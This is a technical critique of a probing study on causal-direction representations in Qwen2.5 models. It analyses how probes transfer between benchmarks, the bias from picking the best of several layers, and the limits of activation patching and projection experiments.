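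Linear probes can recover the label from CounterBench's activations well before layer 20. Probes fitted on CounterBench itself did best at layer 8, and at layer 24 they scored 0.981 and 0.988. So transfer improves because the CLadder probe matches CounterBench's activations better, not because the label has only just become linearly decodable.

A simple model shows how in-distribution accuracy can stay flat while transfer rises. Suppose one coordinate separates forward from reverse questions with strength $a$ in both benchmarks, and another does so with strength $g$ in CLadder only. With equal noise in both coordinates, the best CLadder probe weights them $a$ to $g$, which gives

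$$\text{CLadder accuracy}=\Phi\big(\sqrt{a^2+g^2}\big),\qquad \text{CounterBench accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2+g^2}}\right).$$

Converting both accuracies back with $\Phi^{-1}$ and dividing the second by the first gives $a^2/(a^2+g^2)$, the shared fraction of the signal. This fraction is about 1% at layer 16, 35% at layer 20 and 49% at layer 24 for the adjacent questions, and about 11%, 60% and 65% for the transitive ones. The probe's total signal hardly changes over these layers, but at the later layers much more of it comes from something the two benchmarks have in common.

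These percentages depend on the model being right. As with the new wordings, low transfer could also come from a shift in all the scores, and that shift might be smaller at layer 24.

Ding and Zhang explain the peak by saying that, by layer 24, the representation has factored out the identity of the events and keeps only the abstract relation. CLadder's commonsense stories use real words and CounterBench's use invented ones, so it is reasonable to conclude that the representation is somewhat independent of the names. But the evidence doesn't show that the names have been factored out, because they can stay readable along other vectors. *Vernier* (2026), a study of how variable names affect causal reasoning, trains a classifier at each layer to recognise the family that the names come from. The same method could test Ding and Zhang's explanation, which would gain support if the classifier's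 accuracy fell between layers 16 and 24.

Both benchmarks also tend to mention causes before effects, so they share a cue. If the model represented "same order as in the story" and that representation became independent of the particular names by layer 24, it would produce the same curve as a representation of causal direction.

The difference between the two CounterBench sets slightly favours word order as the explanation. From layer 16 onward, the transitive questions are easier than those about neighbouring events, by 20 questions out of 160 at layer 20 and by 11 at layer 24. If the model worked out the direction link by link, distant events should be harder than neighbouring ones, or at least need more layers. Order of mention would explain the result, because two events at opposite ends of a chain are further apart in the text. A representation of each event's place in the chain would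 also explain it, and would be closer to what we mean by causal direction.

The transfer is also less complete than Ding and Zhang suggest. They call the loss of accuracy "negligibly small" compared with the gap between the probe and the model's answers. At layer 24, the CLadder probe makes 25 errors on the adjacent questions and 14 on the transitive ones, while a probe fitted on CounterBench makes 3 and 2. Adding the anti-commonsense stories doubled the training data but gave accuracies of 0.800 and 0.919, which is no better overall. More CLadder stories of the same kind apparently don't help the probe find what the benchmarks share.

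Transfer is worse at layer 28 than at layer 24. This suggests that the layer 24 probe is not detecting the answer the model is about to give, because transfer should then be best at layer 28, where the unembedding turns the vector into scores for Yes and No.

One possible reason for the fall is that CounterBench's unfamiliar, invented names make its activations differ most from CLadder's at the last layer. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that in Qwen2.5 and other models, harder inputs concentrate the last layer's activation in fewer coordinates, while earlier layers change much less. They link this effect to unfamiliar data. This evidence is indirect, since they did not study how well probes transfer.

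### Depth in other studies

Layer-by-layer probing began with image classifiers, where Alain and Bengio's probes were more accurate in layers closer to the output. This is expected, because the networks were trained to produce the same labels that the probes predicted. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so there is less reason to expect probes for causal direction to be most accurate in the final layers.

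Recent work on truth probes shows a pattern similar to the one in the CounterBench columns. Poulis and colleagues compared a general truth direction with a "polarity" direction, which classifies affirmative statements correctly and negated ones the wrong way round. At layer 7, polarity explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more than polarity did. A probe trained at an early layer on affirmative statements alone would therefore look accurate on similar statements but fail on negated ones. They warn that single-layer studies can mislead for this reason. They also report that truth becomes readable at later layers when establishing it takes several steps of reasoning than when the model can recall it.

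*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measured the angle between truth vectors fitted with and without added context. The vectors were nearly orthogonal in the early layers of all four models. In LLaMA and Mistral, the angle began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the smaller Qwen and SmolLM models, it stayed high until layers 14 to 16 and was smallest at layers 20 to 25. These layers are very close to those at which transfer occurs in Qwen2.5-7B, although the Qwen model and the property studied are different.

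Other results favour the middle and later layers. *Truth Neurons* (2025) found most truthfulness-related neurons in the middle layers and a smaller group in later layers. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), probes and other features for detecting whether a question is answerable generally transferred better to new datasets at layer 31 than at layer 20.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, trained probes on Minerva-7B, an Italian model with 32 layers, to detect whether a prompt contains a false claim. Accuracy on facts outside the training set peaked at 0.77 at layer 10 and was about 0.61 in layers 19 to 29. In image classifiers, *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that the best layer for handling a change in the data varied between datasets. On a set of celebrity photographs, layers well before the end did better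 than the penultimate layer.

The literature gives a reason to expect surface features in early layers and more general ones from the middle onward, but it doesn't single out a layer. It also doesn't identify the shared feature at layer 24, which could be an order comparison, since one that works for any pair of names is also fairly general.

### Do the peaks agree across models?

Because models have different numbers of blocks, layers are usually compared by relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of blocks. Layer 16 is two thirds of the way through a model with 24 blocks but only a fifth of the way through one with 80. The table gives the relative depth of the best layers that Ding and Zhang list for the anti-commonsense questions, using block counts from the models' published configurations. The paper has two lists of best layers, one with the main results and one with the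 checks on fixed layers.

| Model | Blocks | Best layer, main results | Relative depth | Best layer, fixed-layer check | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 16 | 67% | 12 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 16 | 57% | 16 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 28 | 78% | 16 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 8 | 29% | 8 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 28 | 58% | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 32 | 50% | 8 | 13% |
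| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 32 | 40% | 32 | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 16 | 50% | 8 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 30 | 16 | 53% | 16 | 53% |

The best layer varies across models, from 29% to 78% of the depth in one list and from 13% to 57% in the other, and it differs between the lists for five of the nine models. This is to be expected when accuracy is nearly perfect at almost every layer, because a single question can then move the best layer by half the network. Qwen2.5-32B's best layer is 32 in one list and 8 in the other, but its accuracy in the second list is 1.000 at layer 8 and 0.994 at layers 16 and 32.

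Absolute layer number can be a better scale than relative depth for comparing models of different sizes. If matching two names takes three or four blocks, it should take about that many in a large model as well. The high accuracy at layer 8 in models of every size is consistent with this. For changes close to the output, counting back from the last layer may make more sense. The curves for transfer to CounterBench would be more interesting to compare, but Ding and Zhang report one for only a single model.

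### The best of eight layers

A researcher who tries many layers and reports the highest score will tend to report too high a score. Suppose that a probe is at chance at all eight layers of a sweep. On 80 items, each accuracy has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{80}\approx0.056$, and the largest of eight independent standard normal values is 1.42 on average. The expected best accuracy is therefore

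$$0.5 + 1.42\times0.056 \approx 0.58.$$

The best layer also has about a one-in-three chance of reaching an accuracy of 0.60 or more. A sweep over 28 layers would raise the expected best accuracy to about 0.61.

Assuming that layers are independent is close to a worst case, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream and tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of layers has a correlation of $\rho$, the best layer's expected excess over chance shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho=0.8$, its expected accuracy is only 0.54. But questions about the same events may also succeed or fail together, which reduces the effective sample size. If the 80 items amounted to 31 independent ones, the best of eight independent layers would have an average accuracy of 0.63.

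Measured biases vary a good deal. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed models of brain recordings and compared the layer with the best test score with the layer they would have chosen on validation data. They define the selection penalty as

$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat s}^{\text{test}},$$

where $M_s$ is the probe's score at layer $s$ and $\hat s$ is the layer with the best validation score. Over 36 combinations of model, dataset and protocol, the penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In nine of the 36, the choice of layer decided whether an inner layer seemed to beat the output layer.

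The penalty seems to be smaller for language models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) chose among twelve layers and found average penalties of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) scored probes by partial correlation and found that each model's three best layers differed by less than 0.015, so the choice among them hardly mattered. Even so, scores on fresh test data were lower than validation scores in nine of twelve models, by up to 14%.

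Choosing the best layer also inflates measured accuracy less when true accuracy is close to 100%. If a probe's true accuracy is 0.98, its measured accuracy on 160 questions has a standard deviation of about 0.011, so picking the best of eight layers adds roughly one percentage point. This cannot explain Ding and Zhang's headline gap of nearly 50 points.

### Which items chose the layer?

Ding and Zhang describe their layer selection in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they say they choose each model's best layer on commonsense items only and reuse it unchanged, "so the gap is not a selection effect on the reported items". In the appendix, they say they choose the layer with the highest anti-commonsense accuracy when testing transfer between the two kinds of item, which would mean choosing it on the test set.

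The accuracy figures support the appendix. On commonsense questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B is most accurate at layer 16, at 0.994. Layer 8 scores 0.975, the lowest value from layer 4 to layer 24, yet both lists give it as this model's best layer. On anti-commonsense questions, layers 8 and 16 tie at 0.994, so a rule that picks the layer with the highest test accuracy, and the earlier layer in a tie, would choose layer 8. The same rule fits every row of the fixed-layer list, as far as its columns let us check.

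It does not explain the main results, where Qwen2.5-14B's best layer is 28, with an accuracy of 0.994, although layer 16 scores 1.000 in the other list. The two lists also give different accuracies for the layer 16 probe of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 0.969 and 0.988, a difference of three questions out of 160. The results must come from different runs or slightly different procedures, but the paper does not explain the difference.

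None of this changes the main result much. According to the fixed-layer list, using layer 16 for every model would give one fewer correct answer for each of the two largest models and no fewer for the other seven. In the main text, the researchers say they fixed layers 8 and 16 before searching for the best layer, but in the appendix they call the same comparison a check after selection. The accuracies are high enough that the order makes no difference.

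The choice of layer makes a large difference to the CounterBench transfer. Choosing by commonsense accuracy, as the main text describes, leads to layer 16, where the probe scores 0.506 and 0.606. Jeon and colleagues' formula would give penalties of 0.338 and 0.307, well above the largest in their own study. Most of the penalty is not due to chance. In-distribution accuracy is so close to perfect at every layer that it does not indicate which layer will transfer. Ding and Zhang label their choice of layer 24 as post hoc and report the poor results for layer 16 beside it.

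### Choosing a layer without the test set

One way to avoid the bias is nested selection. Researchers set aside one part of the stories and cross-validate probes at every layer on the rest. They then refit a probe at the best layer and test it on the part they set aside. They repeat this for each part and average the test scores. Different rounds may choose different layers, and the average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared nested selection with ordinary cross-validation for probes that predict whether an answer is correct, though the inner loop it describes chose the number of dimensions, not the layer. Ordinary cross-validation gave a score 0.005 higher than nested selection for one model and 0.026 lower for another.

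A simpler option is to fix the layer in advance. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses the middle layer, which would be layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B, except in one experiment that scans every layer. It also runs its entire procedure on noise features to see how often chance produces a positive result, and finds that cross-validation makes chance results more variable than the theory predicts. A similar check for a layer sweep would swap the forward and reverse labels in a random half of the stories, rerun the sweep over all eight layers and record the best score. Repeating this many times would show how high the best score gets by chance.

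Choosing the layer on training data also keeps the test data out of the selection. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated score on the training data, keeping pairs together. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) uses separate validation data and also gives ties to the earlier layer. A rule that doesn't use the test data can still choose a poor layer. The next table shows the results of applying several rules to the Qwen2.5-7B sweep.

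| Rule | Layer | Adjacent | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on CLadder | 16 | 0.506 | 0.606 |
| Earliest layer within one question of the highest on CLadder | 4 | 0.556 | 0.506 |
| Middle of the network, rounded down to a swept layer | 12 | 0.594 | 0.575 |
| Middle of the network, rounded up to a swept layer | 16 | 0.506 | 0.606 |
| Highest accuracy on the other CounterBench set | 24 | 0.844 | 0.913 |
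| No choice, average of layers 4 to 28 | – | 0.663 | 0.721 |

Choosing the earliest layer is a sensible way to break ties when the validation score measures the property the probe is meant to detect. But when the score has saturated on a shallow cue, as it did for the two lie detectors at layers 4 and 5, this rule selects a probe that relies on that cue.

The fifth rule is recommended, which is to choose the layer using questions that differ from the training data in the same way as the test questions but are not the test questions themselves. Choosing the layer with the adjacent questions gives layer 24, where accuracy on the transitive questions is 0.913. Choosing it with the transitive questions also gives layer 24, where accuracy on the adjacent questions is 0.844. Both accuracies match those that Ding and Zhang report, so the selection penalty is zero in both directions, and their admission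 that they picked the layer after seeing the test is less damaging than it sounds.

The two sets come from one benchmark, and perhaps from the same stories, so a layer chosen on one isn't fully independent of the other. It would be better to choose the layer on a different benchmark, or to choose it on half of the CounterBench stories and test on the rest. The study should also report the whole curve, as Ding and Zhang do, because high transfer at layers 20, 24 and 28 is more convincing than a single high value between two low ones.

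New data can now test the prediction that transfer peaks at layer 24. The most informative test would repeat Ding and Zhang's five-by-five comparison of wordings at that layer, since they ran it only at layer 16. If the average transfer between wordings rose well above 0.672, the choice of layer would partly explain the poor result. The same relative depth, 24 of 28 blocks, is about layer 27 in Mistral-7B and layer 41 in Qwen2.5-14B. A transfer peak near those layers would show that the late rise is not specific to Qwen2.5-7B.

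## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe at layer 24 might transfer perfectly between wordings and still read a feature that doesn't affect the model's answers. Testing whether the feature affects them requires intervening on the activation.

Ding and Zhang intervened on Qwen2.5-7B in three ways. They conclude that the model uses the internal direction, although pushing along it does not flip the answer. Their results support a much weaker conclusion, because all three experiments change the state after the last block, where the architecture alone explains most of what they found.

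### Three ways to change an activation

Projecting out removes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen vector or subspace. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the new activation is

$$h' = h - VV^\top h.$$

If the output changes more than it does after a comparable control, it depended on something along $V$ at that point. This may not be the property the researcher had in mind, since one vector can carry several properties. A null result is weaker evidence, because the same information may also be present along another vector or at another token position.

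Projecting out $V$ sets the component of $h$ along $V$ to zero, which may be far from any value it normally takes. Replacing that component with its average over many prompts avoids this problem and still removes the differences between prompts along $V$. This gives $h' = h - VV^\top(h-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the average of $h$ over those prompts.

Shifting changes how far the activation lies along a single unit vector $v$ and leaves everything else alone:

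$$h' = h + (\alpha - v^\top h)\,v.$$

The component along $v$ is now $\alpha$, which can be a fixed number or the component's value from another prompt. A simpler version adds the same multiple of $v$ to every activation. If the model's answer changes as predicted, changing the component along $v$ is enough to control the answer.

Activation patching copies the whole state from a donor prompt $j$ into the run on a recipient prompt $i$:

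$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_j^{(\ell)}.$$

The remaining blocks then run as usual. If the recipient's answer changes to the donor's, the state at that layer and position carries enough information to determine the answer. But patching transfers everything in that state, including the causal direction, the word order, the names and any answer the model has already computed. It can therefore show where the information is, but not which feature changed the answer.

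### Removing the difference between paired questions

In the first experiment, Ding and Zhang took 30 pairs of forward and reverse questions about commonsense stories. They measured how much the model's next-token probabilities differed within each pair, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. They then removed the main vector of the paired differences and measured the divergence again.

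They compared this with removing the corresponding vector from nonsense items, removing a random vector, and applying LEACE. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, edits activations so that no linear classifier can use them to predict a given label.

| Removed from the state after the last block | Change in divergence |
|---|---|
| Pair-difference vector, commonsense items | −96.3% |
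| Pair-difference vector, nonsense items | −31.7% |
| Direction label, by LEACE | −21.6% |
| Random vector | +0.7% |

Ding and Zhang take the first row as evidence that the vector participates in the model's internal comparison of the two questions. However, a large drop was almost inevitable. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two states in a pair, the difference after the removal is

$$\Delta' = \Delta - VV^\top\Delta.$$

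They chose $V$ to capture as much of the paired differences as possible, so $\Delta'$ is small by design. Their formula computes $V$ from all the commonsense pairs, presumably including the 30 they tested. After the last block, only a normalisation step and the unembedding remain, and these turn two nearly identical states into two nearly identical outputs.

The same procedure would probably give a similar result for pairs of polite and rude prompts, or pairs that differ only in the order of two names. For small differences, the divergence grows with the square of the difference, so a fall of 96.3% leaves about $\sqrt{0.037}\approx19\%$ of the difference that affects the output. A single vector therefore accounts for most of the output difference within these pairs, but no computation remains that could use it.

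The random control adds little evidence because a random vector captures only a tiny share of any difference in 3,584 dimensions, so removing it could hardly have changed the divergence. The control also does not rule out damage from pushing activations outside their normal range, although Ding and Zhang say it does. On commonsense prompts, the component along their own vector averages 26.25 with a standard deviation of 3.79, so setting it to zero moves it by almost seven standard deviations. Both questions might then produce the same extreme output, which alone would shrink the divergence.

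The nonsense vector is a more useful comparison. Removing it had about a third of the effect of removing the commonsense vector, which suggests that the difference between paired outputs is only partly the same for the two kinds of story.

### What the LEACE result suggests

I think the LEACE figure should worry Ding and Zhang more than it does. They treat LEACE as a control that their vector beats, but if LEACE erased the label that distinguishes forward from reverse questions and the outputs stayed almost 80% as far apart as before, then most of the difference between the outputs comes from something other than that label.

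LEACE and projecting out remove different things. For a label with two values, LEACE makes the average activation the same for both values. When a linear classifier can separate the two groups perfectly, this amounts to subtracting the average pair difference from every pair, which leaves each pair's deviation from that average. Projecting out removes both the average difference and the deviations.

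Suppose that the differences along the vector have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ across pairs, and that nothing else affects the output. The average divergence is then roughly proportional to $m^2+s^2$, and LEACE removes only the $m^2$ part:

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2} = 0.216, \qquad s \approx 1.9\,m.$$

If the differences are normally distributed, about 30% of pairs differ in the opposite direction from the average. The vector would then order the forward and reverse questions correctly in only about 70% of pairs, far fewer than the probe does. This estimate assumes that Ding and Zhang fitted LEACE to the forward/reverse label on the same pairs, which they do not state explicitly.

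The vector is computed from the paired differences, so it is not the probe vector, which comes from fitting a classifier. The experiment also altered the state after the last block, 20 blocks after layer 8, where the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B sits. Even a convincing result after the last block would not show whether the model uses what the probe reads at layer 8.

### Shifting along the vector

In the second experiment, Ding and Zhang set the component along the same vector to a fixed value and checked the model's Yes/No answers to the 80 anti-commonsense questions. The component normally averages 24.09 on these questions.

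| Change | Accuracy | Share of Yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 67.5% |
| Set to the commonsense average, 26.25 | 0.512 | 68.8% |
| Set to 33.83, two standard deviations above that average | 0.487 | 71.3% |
| Same kind of change along the nonsense vector | 0.512 | 68.8% |
| Same kind of change along a random vector | 0.500 | 67.5% |

None of these changes is distinguishable from noise. Ding and Zhang sensibly describe the result as a failure to detect an effect with this sample and this size of push, and say they could not have detected changes smaller than about ten percentage points.

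Accuracy is a poor measure for this experiment, because even a shift that turned every answer into Yes would only move it to 0.475. The number of Yes answers is the better measure, and it rose by at most three.

The shifts also moved the component much less than projecting it out did. Moving the average from 24.09 to 26.25 is about half a standard deviation, and the largest shift is a little under 10 units, whereas projecting out moved the component by about 26 on commonsense prompts. The outcome measures differ too. The KL divergence covers every token in the vocabulary, so it can collapse without any change in whether Yes is more likely than No. These two experiments therefore don't show that the vector is necessary but not sufficient. They would be comparable if they used the same questions, the same outcome measure and shifts of the same size.

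Ding and Zhang mention a better version of their method, which copies the component from the paired question instead of using one value for all questions. This would shift each question towards its pair, so the predicted change would differ between forward and reverse questions. All their reported results use fixed values.

### Patching after the last block

In the third experiment, they took 42 anti-commonsense questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced each one's last-token state with that from a commonsense question the model had answered correctly. In 40 of the 42 pairs, the two questions had the same type of causal graph.

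| State used | Correct answers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Original state | 0 |
| The question's own state, copied back in | 0 |
| Original state plus the average difference from the donors | 8 |
| State from a random other question | 13 |
| State from a matched commonsense donor | 24 |

Ding and Zhang conclude that the full state carries enough information to correct more than half of the wrong answers. The trouble is that the last token's state after the last block determines the next-token probabilities completely:

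$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,N(h^{(L)})\big),$$

where $N$ is the final normalisation, $U$ is the unembedding and $L$ is the number of blocks. Nothing else from the recipient's run enters this formula. If the donor's state replaces $h^{(L)}$, the output must be exactly the donor's output, and the story in the recipient's prompt has no influence at all.

The experiment therefore counts how many donors happened to have the answer that the recipient needed. If $a_{d(i)}$ is the model's ordinary answer to donor $d(i)$ and $y_i$ is the correct answer to question $i$, the number of "corrected" answers is

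$$\sum_{i=1}^{42} \mathbf{1}\big[a_{d(i)} = y_i\big].$$

For example, suppose the correct answer to a question about ear shape is No. The question counts as corrected if the donor was a question about smoking that the model had correctly answered No, even though the model's assessment of ear shape has not changed.

Ding and Zhang don't list the donors' answers, but we can estimate how many would match by coincidence. In the shift experiment's baseline, the model gave 54 Yes answers and got 40 questions right. With 38 questions whose answer is Yes, this implies that 28 of its 40 wrong answers were Yes, so about 70% of the wrong questions needed No. On the commonsense questions, the model answered Yes 51 times and was right 43 times. If about half of those questions have the answer Yes, then about 63% of the correctly answered ones, from which the donors came, had the answer Yes. The chance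 of a match is

$$0.70\times0.37 + 0.30\times0.63 \approx 0.45,$$

or about 19 of 42, with a standard deviation of about 3. The observed 24 is somewhat higher, but within the range that chance could produce. Matching by graph type could also raise the number, if questions about the same type of graph tend to have the same answer.

The random donors' score of 13 has the same explanation. Most of the wrong questions needed No, so a group of donors scores higher the more often its members answer No. Ding and Zhang instead attribute the 13 to a mild preference for Yes when the state is "scrambled", but a state copied from another question isn't scrambled and produces that question's answer.

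They also infer from the weak result for the average difference that the useful information is specific to each item. This is true only in the sense that some questions needed Yes and others No, and applying the same change to every question cannot produce both answers.

All of this assumes that their code overwrote the output of the last block, as their notation implies. If it overwrote the input, that block could still attend to the recipient's story, and the patched answers would match the donor's closely but not exactly. Comparing each patched answer with the donor's original answer would show which one the code overwrote, and this needs no new experiment if the answers are in the released data.

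### Patching earlier in the network

Patching becomes informative when enough blocks remain after the patch for the recipient's prompt to influence the answer. *Vernier*, a preprint from June 2026, comes closer to meeting this condition. It investigates why models answer CLadder questions differently when Caliper's placeholders replace the variable names.

The experiment copied the last token's state from a run on each question with its real names into a run on the placeholder version. The effect was strongest at a relative depth of 0.8, about layer 22 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. After copying at that depth, the model's answer matched its answer to the named version on 97% of questions. Accuracy on the placeholder version rose from 53.5% to 60.5%, close to the 61.5% for the named version. Agreement was 99.5% in Qwen2.5-14B and at least 98% in Llama-3.1-8B.

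As a control, the study also used the state from an unrelated question, which gave 68.5% agreement. This figure is of limited use as a floor because it may depend on how unevenly the model's answers are split. If the patched answer follows the unrelated donor, agreement measures how often two unrelated questions have the same answer. For a model that gives one of the two answers 80% of the time, that would be $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$.

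The more relevant comparison is how often the two versions agree without a patch. Their accuracies differ by 8 percentage points, so the model must have given different answers on at least 8% of the questions. Agreement was thus at most 92% without the patch, and the patch raised it to 97%. It may have been much lower than 92%, in which case the patch had a larger effect. Another control, in which the donor question had a different answer, provides stronger evidence. The patched answer moved towards the donor's, and accuracy fell.

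So by four fifths of the way through these models, the last token's state largely determines the answer. This is evidence about where the answer forms, because several later blocks could still have used the placeholder version to override the copied state. But it doesn't show that the state represents causal direction. The transferred answers were wrong almost 40% of the time, as were the named version's own answers.

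### No single correction for placeholder prompts

*Vernier* also tested whether one fixed correction could turn placeholder states into named ones. The correction had the form

$$T(h) = h + C_k h + b,$$

where $b$ is the average difference between the two versions and $C_k$ is a matrix of rank $k$, fitted on 500 pairs of questions. With $b$ alone, neither the accuracy nor the gap between the versions changed. With a rank of 4 or more, accuracy on placeholder questions fell. In Qwen2.5-7B it dropped from 54% to 48%, and the gap grew from 8.0 to 13.5 points. Small neural networks, tried at four depths, did not close the gap either.

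The average difference fails because it is a fixed vector, which moves every answer the same way. Some placeholder questions need their answer moved towards Yes and others towards No. This failure resembles the weak result for the average difference in Ding and Zhang's patching.

The failure of the more flexible maps is harder to interpret because fitting a matrix for 3,584 coordinates from 500 pairs can easily lead to overfitting. A suitable map might exist but require more data to find, so the conclusion that no low-rank map works applies only to the maps tested and the amount of data used.

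Fine-tuning on both versions of the questions closed the gap, raising the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B to 86.8% with names and 89.3% with placeholders. *Vernier* takes this, together with the patching results, as evidence that the placeholder states already held the relevant information but the model used it incorrectly. However, accuracy on both versions rose by more than 24 points, so the training must have taught the model a great deal about answering CLadder questions besides how to treat placeholders.

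### A truth direction that affects some answers

Studies of other properties show more clearly what a positive result looks like. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B when the model was instructed to answer factual questions incorrectly. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. Projecting out the probe's vector at layer 20, about halfway through the network, flipped 18.1% of the model's True/False answers.

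This is decent evidence that the model uses something along that vector. Unlike in Ding and Zhang's experiments, the output wasn't determined in advance, and the model still gave a valid True or False answer every time. But the probe vector, though nearly perfect, mattered for fewer than one in five answers.

Tiwari and colleagues then asked which parts of the vector were responsible. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned feature vectors, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe flipped 6% to 7% of the answers. Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both alignment and estimated influence on the output flipped 12.1%, while removing 16 random features flipped less than 1%.

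The closely aligned features changed the probe's score about three times as much as the influential ones did, but changed the model's answers half as often. A feature's large weight in a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that feature.

In a test on 800 statements, removing the 16 influential features changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The removal seems to have made the model less likely to answer True in general. It did not make the model honest, or even consistently reverse its answers. If a similar experiment on causal direction pushed nearly all answers towards No, that would show that the vector affects the answer, but not that it encodes which event causes which.

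### Choosing a probe by its effect on the output

How a researcher fits a probe can determine whether its vector affects the model's output. Emneby and colleagues found that unregularised probes predicted well but their vectors barely influenced the output. They also varied the regularisation strength and measured the effect of each resulting vector.

They prompted Llama-2-7B to complete a person's birth year, then copied the component along the probe vector from one person's run into another's, for example from someone born in the 1980s to someone born in the 1920s. If the model uses the vector, the predicted decade should move towards the first person's.

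| Vector | Squared error from the donor's decade | Angle to the vector trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Regularised probe, strength chosen by its effect | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Vector trained directly on outcomes | 6.4 | 0° |

The error of 13.7 is the same as with no intervention. The last row uses Distributed Alignment Search, which trains a vector on the results of such swaps rather than on predicting the birth year from the activation. It's encouraging that the regularised probe came so close to it, since the probe was trained only on prediction. But more regularisation helped only up to a point, after which the effect weakened.

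Ding and Zhang used a single strength, but one could fit probes at several strengths and choose among them by the effect of swapping their components between paired questions. Whether this helps with a yes/no label is an open question.

### Readable features with little effect

Other studies found almost no effect. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training checkpoints. Probes reached an AUC of at least 0.990 from training step 1,000 onward. Adding the probe vector to the activation had no detectable effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, and it made the correct answer less likely in four of the other five.

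With 48 tests and this threshold, chance alone would produce about two exceptions, so the five may not mean much. The noise in the two largest models was also about twice the largest effect measured in any model, so Xun could have missed small effects there. Although the probes succeeded early in training, the 12-billion-parameter model's own scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones after 1,000 steps (AUC 0.524), so the probe may have been detecting some simple feature of the prompt. If so, there is no reason to expect its vector to control the answer.

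Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. Linear probes could read properties such as whether a maze path was valid with about 90% accuracy, but projecting out the probe vectors had no more effect than projecting out random ones. The states did matter, since replacing one of them with the state from a different maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. The network may spread the information over so many vectors that removing one makes no difference.

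The clearest case is in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026). They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where the model must predict which kind of bracket closes next. Probes could read each position's nesting depth, but projecting out that information did not change accuracy in the harder versions of the task.

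However, blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on widely separated brackets by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking attention to a random position. The model finds the matching bracket through attention and does not need the nesting depth in the residual stream to make its prediction.

Further tests showed that depth and distance help determine where the attention goes, so the model makes some use of them. A feature can contribute to an intermediate step even when removing it from the residual stream leaves the answer unchanged.

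Sharma and colleagues also patched activations, and their results contain another example of the last-block problem. Patching the state after the second layer's attention restored the correct answer in every case, but this was guaranteed because the remaining steps work on that position alone. Patching the same position just before that attention step restored nothing, so the lookup happens in the second layer's attention.

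A language model could answer questions about causes similarly. The last token might attend to the sentence "smoking brings on lung cancer" and get the answer from there, without using the feature that a probe reads at layer 8. Blocking attention from the last token to that sentence, layer by layer, would test this without using a probe vector.

### Swapping direction without swapping order

A direct test of the probe for causal direction would change the component along the probe vector $w$ at the layer where the probe works, with most of the network still to run. Taking the new value from a donor prompt keeps it within the normal range:

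$$h' = h + \frac{w^\top h_{\text{donor}} - w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The eight prompts about stress and insomnia include suitable donors. The recipient here is "Stress leads to insomnia. Does stress cause insomnia?", and its answer is Yes. Each of the two donors below differs from the recipient in only one of the two features that Ding and Zhang's pairs confound.

| Donor story, same question | What differs from the recipient | If the vector carries causal direction and the model uses it | If it carries matching word order and the model uses it |
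|---|---|---|---|
| Stress results from insomnia. | which event is the cause | moves towards No | no change |
| Insomnia results from stress. | which event the story mentions first | no change | moves towards No |

If neither swap has an effect, the model probably doesn't use this vector at this layer, whatever information the vector carries. The outcome should be the difference between the scores for Yes and No, not just which word scores higher. A shift of the same length along a random vector would be a fair control.

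A vector that already carried the model's answer would produce the same pattern as one that carried causal direction, because the answer also differs only for the first donor. This is a reason to run the test at an early layer such as layer 8, well before the depth where *Vernier* found the answer nearly fixed.
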